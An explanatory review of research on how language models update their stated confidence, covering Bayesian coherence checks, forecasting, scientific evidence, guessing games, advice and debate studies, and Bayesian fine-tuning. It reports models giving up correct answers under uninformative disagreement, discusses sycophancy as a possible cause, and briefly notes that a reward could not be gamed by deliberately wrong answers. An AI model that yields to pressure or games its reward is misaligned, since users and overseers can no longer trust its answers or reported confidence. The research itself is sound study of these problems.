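The martingale and movement checks apply to a fixed claim, but a model usually states its confidence in the answer it currently favours, and that answer may change. In the example, the model is 60% confident before the test that the claim is false. A positive result makes it 72.7% confident that the claim is true, and a negative result makes it 85.7% confident that the claim is false. Confidence in the favoured answer rises either way, to an average of 80%, even though the updating is coherent. A researcher who applied the martingale check to these figures would wrongly find a bias.

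*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), which concerns how well an attacker can guess a secret, defines the chance that the best guess is right before and after an observation y:

before: maxₓ P(x), after: Σ_y P(y) · maxₓ P(x | y)

On average, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly is never lower after an observation than before it, because the attacker could always keep the original guess, whose average chance of being right does not change. The average chance rises only if some observation would make a different guess better.

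New evidence can still lower a rational model's confidence in its best answer. If the model started 80% confident that the claim was true, a negative result would reduce that to 50%, making both answers equally likely.

Steadily rising confidence was a reasonable goal in Zhang and colleagues' guessing games, partly because they kept only games in which the guesser eventually identified the right answer. Confidence rose more consistently when they measured it for the right answer instead of the model's current answer.

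Someone who knows that a claim is true can expect evidence to raise the model's confidence in it on average. Turing noticed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true claim is never negative. If the claim in the example is true, the model's confidence will average 61% after the test, up from 40%, though one time in five it will fall to 14.3%. If the claim is false, the model's confidence will average 26%. From the model's position, either case is possible, so its expected confidence after the test is still 0.4 × 61% + 0.6 × 26% = 40%.

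*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) sets the goal of matching confidence to accuracy at every turn of a conversation, which allows confidence to fall. Evidence-state calibration, the standard Li and colleagues use, also allows this because it ties changes in confidence to changes in the model's chance of answering correctly.

### Coherent but miscalibrated

A model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because the rule doesn't check the numbers that go into it. Suppose the model uses the figures in the example, so it always states 72.7% after a positive result and 14.3% after a negative one. The table shows what its confidence should have been if one of its assumptions is wrong:

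| Actual situation | Right confidence after positive | Right confidence after negative | Model's average confidence after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's figures are correct | 72.7% | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Only 20% of such claims are true | 50.0% | 5.9% | 33.0% |
| The test is positive for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones | 50.0% | 30.8% | 42.3% |

With the wrong prior, the model's probability for the claim is too high after either result. Its average confidence drifts from 40% towards the true rate of 20%, so it fails the martingale check in practice, although its own probabilities imply no drift. Its confidence also moves too little relative to the fall in its uncertainty. A researcher might mistake this for underreaction, even though the model gives the evidence the right weight.

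With the wrong likelihoods, the model gives the test too much weight. It is overconfident by about 23 points after a positive result, but its average confidence shifts by only about 2 points. If it started from a correct prior of 50%, its average would not shift at all. Its confidence would be 80% or 20% when it should be 60% or 40%, and it would pass both checks however much data the researcher collected. In that case, temperature scaling with T of about 3.4 would correct the error, but fitting T requires claims whose truth is known. Treating copied reports as independent is another likelihood error, which would raise confidence to 91.4% when 72.7% was right.

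A failed check is also hard to interpret. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a result by Molavi that almost any collection of posteriors could come from Bayes' rule if the model of the evidence may be wrong. Their average must still give no weight to possibilities that the prior ruled out. A predictable change in confidence may therefore come from applying Bayes' rule correctly with wrong assumptions about the evidence.

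Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Augenblick and Rabin give the case of a forecaster who forgets every signal except the latest. In the running example, where test results are independent, such a model would report 72.7% after each positive result and 14.3% after each negative one. It would be calibrated at every step, because those are the shares of claims that are true given only the latest result. But the expected squared movement in its confidence from one result to the next would be 0.109, while its uncertainty would not fall on average, however many results it received.

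## How models revise their confidence in practice

Nobody knows the exact likelihoods for most real evidence, so experiments on revision have to choose a standard for how much confidence should change. Some use the change in a human crowd's forecast, some use what turned out to be true, and others control the evidence tightly enough to calculate the right change with Bayes' rule. The choice matters because models seem to revise their confidence too little by one standard and far too much by another.

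### Forecasts after a news report

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people post and revise probabilities for future events, and kept only those with at least 100 forecasts. They treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something relevant had happened, so they searched the previous week's news and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of questions and news items.

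Yuan and colleagues tested three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and three ordinary models built on the same base models. Each model rated how likely an event was, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain). It did this first with the question alone, then in a separate prompt that added a news headline.

The researchers classed each change in a model's probability as up, down or unchanged, and compared it with the crowd's change over the same period. The models matched the crowd in 22% to 35% of cases, and the reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Random guessing among the three labels would match 33% of the time, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that models often move in the right direction. When asked only for the direction, without probabilities, the two larger reasoning models matched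 the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. They matched less often when given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly to news. Their error measures can't establish this, because squaring an error treats a change ten points too small the same as one ten points too large. The rating scale also makes small revisions impossible. If the crowd's forecast moves from 60% to 65%, a model can only stay at 6 or jump to 7, and staying counts as a mismatch. The direction-only test, in which the two larger models favoured "still", is better evidence for the conclusion.

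Scoring a single forecast against the final outcome penalizes reasonable uncertainty, because the outcome is always 0% or 100%. This is the argument for using the crowd as the standard instead. Over many questions, however, the Brier score still favours the true probability, so outcomes would be a noisy but fair standard.

The crowd also had more information than the model, because its members could read other news and knew how much time had passed. For example, one question was whether the US Senate will weaken or abolish the filibuster before January 2029, and the chance of that should fall as the deadline approaches, even without any news. A model could therefore respond correctly to one headline and still disagree with the crowd.

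The crowd may also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite Metaculus's record, in which roughly half of the observed frequencies lie inside a 90% interval around perfect calibration. About 90% would lie inside it if the crowd were perfectly calibrated. Their formula for converting crowd forecasts into a reference also distorts them, because its output never exceeds 73%. It converts a crowd forecast of 90% to 70%, and shrinks a rise from 90% to 99% to less than three points. A model that copied the crowd exactly would therefore appear to disagree with it.

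### Scientific results shown one at a time

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 96,000 biological hypotheses with known answers. Some hypotheses concern the effects of drugs, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. Others concern the genes that cancer cells need to survive or the effects of genetic variants on human traits. The model estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true from the results of related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in different cells. To study how the model revises its estimates, they took 256 hypotheses from each of the three fields and tested the model with every number of results from 0 to 16.

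On average, all the models' probabilities rose after supporting results, fell after opposing ones and changed little after inconclusive ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, because their probabilities were generally too low.

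Half the hypotheses are true by design, but true ones are probably much rarer in the original data, so low probabilities might fit better there. Telling the models to start from 50% slightly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

The size of the confidence changes was a separate problem. Igoe and colleagues converted each change into decibans of evidence. Among cases with similar starting probabilities, they then checked how much the actual odds that the hypothesis was true differed between large and small changes. The slope of this relation, β, is 1 if the changes are the right size and below 1 if the model overreacts.

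Every model had a β below 1, which means it changed its confidence more than the evidence justified. For Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning, β was 0.13. If that model moves from 50% to 91%, a change of 10 decibans, the evidence on average justifies a change of only 1.3 decibans, to 57%. The two commercial models also overreacted, but by less. Random variation in the stated probabilities also lowers β, so it may account for some of the excess.

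Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Brier score as a reward. The model couldn't exploit this reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with low confidence, because it didn't choose the hypotheses. The resulting model, Ibis0, reached a β of 0.89 without reasoning, which is statistically compatible with 1. Another version, which output a single number instead of text, ranked hypotheses best, with an AUROC of 0.820, and had the best Brier score, 0.177, but its β was only 0.41. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still change its confidence by the wrong amount.

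The numerical version also failed the coherence tests more clearly than the versions that wrote their answers. It gave early evidence about 1 deciban more weight than later evidence. Reasoning before answering reduced this difference by about half a deciban, both before and after training.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether weights of evidence add by pairing a supporting result with a matching opposing one and comparing their joint weight with the sum of their separate weights. The two differed by 7.54 decibans, a factor of almost 6 in the odds, for the untrained model without reasoning. They differed by 4.16 decibans for the numerical version and by less than 1 for the written versions. Weights add exactly only when the two results are conditionally independent. Related experiments may not be, so a small difference isn't necessarily an error.

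Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, and the models tended to depart from this ranking in the same ways. All gave less weight than the biologists did to evidence from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. On human traits, all gave more weight to indirect evidence about the same genetic variant. The models may share a bias from similar training text. But Ibis0 learned from experimental outcomes and still gave little weight to evidence from other drugs, so the biologists may overrate that evidence.

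Training in two of the fields improved calibration in the third but did not improve ranking. All three fields have equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, so the improvement may reflect little more than a tendency to keep confidence near 50%.

A calibrated model can also help decide which experiment to look at next, if the system calculates the expected gain. Igoe and colleagues simulated possible results for each candidate experiment and estimated how much Ibis0's uncertainty would fall. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 when a model simply picked one. However, they also used Ibis0 to measure the gain, which favours choices based on its own probabilities. The method was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when judged by the probability given to the truth.

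### Confidence across a series of hints

In guessing games, the experimenter controls what each turn reveals. Zhang and colleagues used two such games, one about cities and one about everyday things, along with two sets of quiz questions whose clues grow more specific. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the models only had to guess and give their confidence.

To compare conversations of different lengths, Zhang and colleagues grouped turns by how far through the conversation they came. Their calibration error averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the B groups:

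InfoECE = (1/B) · Σ_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

They also compared every pair of turns in a conversation, counted how often confidence was higher at the later turn and how often it was lower, and divided the difference by the number of pairs. A score of 1 means that confidence always rises. Each cell gives the calibration error and then this trend score:

| Readout | Llama-3.1-70B, cities | Llama-3.1-70B, quiz | Qwen2.5-72B, cities | Qwen2.5-72B, quiz |
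|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated at once | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.73 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.73 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.64 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.84 | 0.33 / 0.66 |

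(The quiz is GRACE, one of the two quiz sets.)

P(Sufficient), a model's estimate of the probability that the hints establish the answer as the only correct one, clearly passes both tests only for Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen2.5-72B, stated confidence rises at least as steadily as P(Sufficient) on the quiz, but it is far too high. The calibration test is also lenient because it doesn't measure discrimination.

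Confidence could also rise simply because a conversation gets longer. The filler that Zhang and colleagues put in place of some hints tests for this. These are some of the results for cities:

| Model and readout | Before | After filler | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, P(Sufficient) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, P(Sufficient) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
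| Qwen2.5-72B, P(True) | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, stated after reasoning | 78.4% | 78.8% | 88.4% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, filler raised P(True) slightly more than a real hint did, so P(True) mostly tracked the number of turns. P(Sufficient) usually fell after filler. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a strength, but filler has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave confidence unchanged, so a fall from 14.3% to 3.0% is also an error. The drop for Qwen2.5-72B after a real hint is harder to judge, because a good hint can show that the current guess is wrong and leave the model less sure of its next one.

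The format of the hints affected models' confidence even when the information stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues put all the hints so far into one short summary, accuracy changed little. But in the game about everyday things, Qwen2.5-7B's P(Sufficient) fell from 63% in conversation to 13% with the summary. Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence on cities rose from 81% to 88%.

### Changing an answer after advice

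Besides hints that help it find an answer, a model can receive advice that its answer is wrong. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude. A second prompt then presented another model's answer and that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer.

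Confidence came from the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled with a temperature of 3.3. Because the adviser's accuracy was stated, Bayes' rule gives the right final confidence in the first answer. The table shows how far Gemma 3 12B's average confidence lay above or below it:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
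| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

Seeing its own answer made the model about 21 points too confident, although the answer contained no new evidence about the city. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice raised it only 1.1 times as much as it should have. For example, if the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37% and make the model switch answers.

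The confidence level below which the model usually switched answers shows the same excess. As with misleading hints, switching is rational only when the source is more reliable than the model's own judgement, so an adviser who is right 60% of the time should change the model's answer only when the model's confidence is below 60%. With its first answer hidden, however, the model switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 92%, or 96% when the adviser was 70% accurate. In decibans, it gave the 60% adviser about six times the weight it deserved and the 70% adviser just under four times. This calculation assumes that the two models err independently, although according to the prompt they were trained on the same data.

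Opposing advice changed the model's answer in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for this difference. The model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had planted in an easy task, so it wasn't simply copying. The difference persisted when the prompt contained all the facts needed for the question. But it disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, so it depended on the answer being presented as the model's own.

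The study also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see, and GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight. The study couldn't compare o1-preview's confidence with Bayes' rule because OpenAI hides the model's token probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva describe both biases as common to diverse models. The models named in the earlier version date from 2024 and early 2025, so the biases may be larger or smaller in current systems.

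Debates also test confidence under opposition. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and had each side privately rate its chance of winning after every round. Because only one side can win, the two chances should add up to 100%, but Prasad and Nguyen found that both sides thought they would win. A debater can see its own case throughout, much like a model that can see its first answer.

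### How pressure differs from evidence

When a user writes "Are you sure?", the challenge is evidence only if the user challenges wrong answers and right ones at different rates. If the user challenges 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, a challenge is twice as likely after a wrong answer, so a model that was 80% confident should drop to 67%. If the user challenges every answer, the user is only applying pressure. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so confidence should stay at 80%. Repeating the challenge adds no evidence unless the user has learned something new in the meantime.

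On a two-option question, advice from a source that is right 50% of the time carries no information, so when it contradicts a model's answer, it is little more than pressure to switch. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B still switched more than half the time after such advice unless its confidence was above 77%. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because the model sampled its second answer afresh. But an uninformative source shouldn't raise that threshold above 50%.

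Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user, may contribute to this. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences could make models too deferential. But they argue that sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should overvalue both agreement and disagreement, and the models they tested overvalued only disagreement. The advice came from another model, so the experiment didn't measure how these models respond to an insistent user.

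A model may also change its answer because of how the source of an opposing opinion is labelled. The models Ravikiran and Vohra tested gave up a correct answer far more often when the opposing opinion was attributed to an expert than to a majority. An expert's opinion deserves some weight, but nobody can calculate how much unless the expert's accuracy is stated, so tests that omit it can't distinguish deference from reasonable trust.

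### Training models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Bayesian teaching trains a model to copy a program that applies Bayes' rule, instead of rewarding the model for good probabilities. Qiu and colleagues developed the method on a flight-booking task. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) then examined what the trained models had learned.

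In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature x a fixed weight θ from −1 to 1 and chooses the flight with the highest total:

value of a flight = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

The assistant isn't given the weights. Each weight can take five values, so there are at most 625 combinations. The Bayesian program keeps a probability for each combination, updates these probabilities after every choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

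One copy of a language model learned to reproduce the program's recommendations, and another learned from the flights the user actually chose. With Gemma 2 9B, the first copy agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time after training, and the second agreed 69% of the time. The untrained model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance.

Training a model to copy a program that is sometimes wrong works better than training it on the right answers, because early on the right answers depend on preferences the model has had no chance to observe. The program's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, so they are less noisy examples to learn from. With enough data, training on the right answers should in principle lead to the same probabilities.

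The trained model imitated more of the program's behaviour than its top choice. Its uncertainty correlated with the program's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other model. When it disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the program's probabilities inside the models. A probe could recover estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately from the one taught by the program. To test whether the models used these estimates, they replaced them with others and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The model taught by the program scored 77% and the other scored 52%, where chance is 50%.

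They then passed the recovered estimates to the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose by only 2 points for the model taught by the program but by 9 points for the other. The first model was therefore using nearly all the information the probe could find, and its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect estimates of the preferences. The second model contained useful information that it didn't use in its recommendations.

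The gains carried over to new flight conversations and reordered evidence, and the advantage over training on true choices also appeared in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the models only on flights, so the results don't show whether the skill transfers to news or science. The tests also measure agreement with the program, and a model can match the program's choices without stating calibrated probabilities.

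The main limit of this method is that the model needs a program to imitate. To write one, somebody has to list every possible set of preferences and how likely each choice would be under each set. No such list exists for the possible meanings of a news report. Igoe and colleagues' training with the Brier score is easier to apply to real evidence because it requires only outcomes, though it requires many of them.

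### When models move too little and when too much

Models most clearly revise their confidence too much in response to biological evidence, and to opposing advice when their first answer is hidden. They most clearly revise it too little when they can see their first answer. The forecasting study also suggests that models revise too little, but its models never saw their earlier ratings, so attachment to a first answer can't explain that result.

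The findings may conflict partly because Yuan and colleagues measured changes in percentage points, while Igoe and colleagues used log odds. Moving from 2% to 6% and moving from 50% to 54% are both changes of four points, but the first roughly triples the odds and counts as 5.0 decibans, while the second counts as 0.7. A model that gives mostly low probabilities, as the commercial models did on biology, could therefore seem to update too little when measured in points and too much when measured in log odds.

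The studies also used different kinds of evidence. The adviser's message directly contradicted the model and included a number, whereas a model has to work out what a headline implies for a question. The small models in the forecasting study may often have failed to make that connection. The weight models gave to advisers also resembles a pattern in people, who overreact most to weak evidence. If models share this pattern, tests that use weak evidence will find overreaction, while tests that use decisive evidence may find underreaction.

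Two measures of the same model's confidence can move in opposite directions. After a real hint about a city, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell from 69% to 60%, while its P(True) rose from 40% to 50%. A possible reason is that a model's reported confidence partly measures its commitment to an answer, as Kumaran (2026) proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Testing whether new evidence has made an answer more likely to be right would then require a measure that doesn't rise merely because the model has already chosen an answer.
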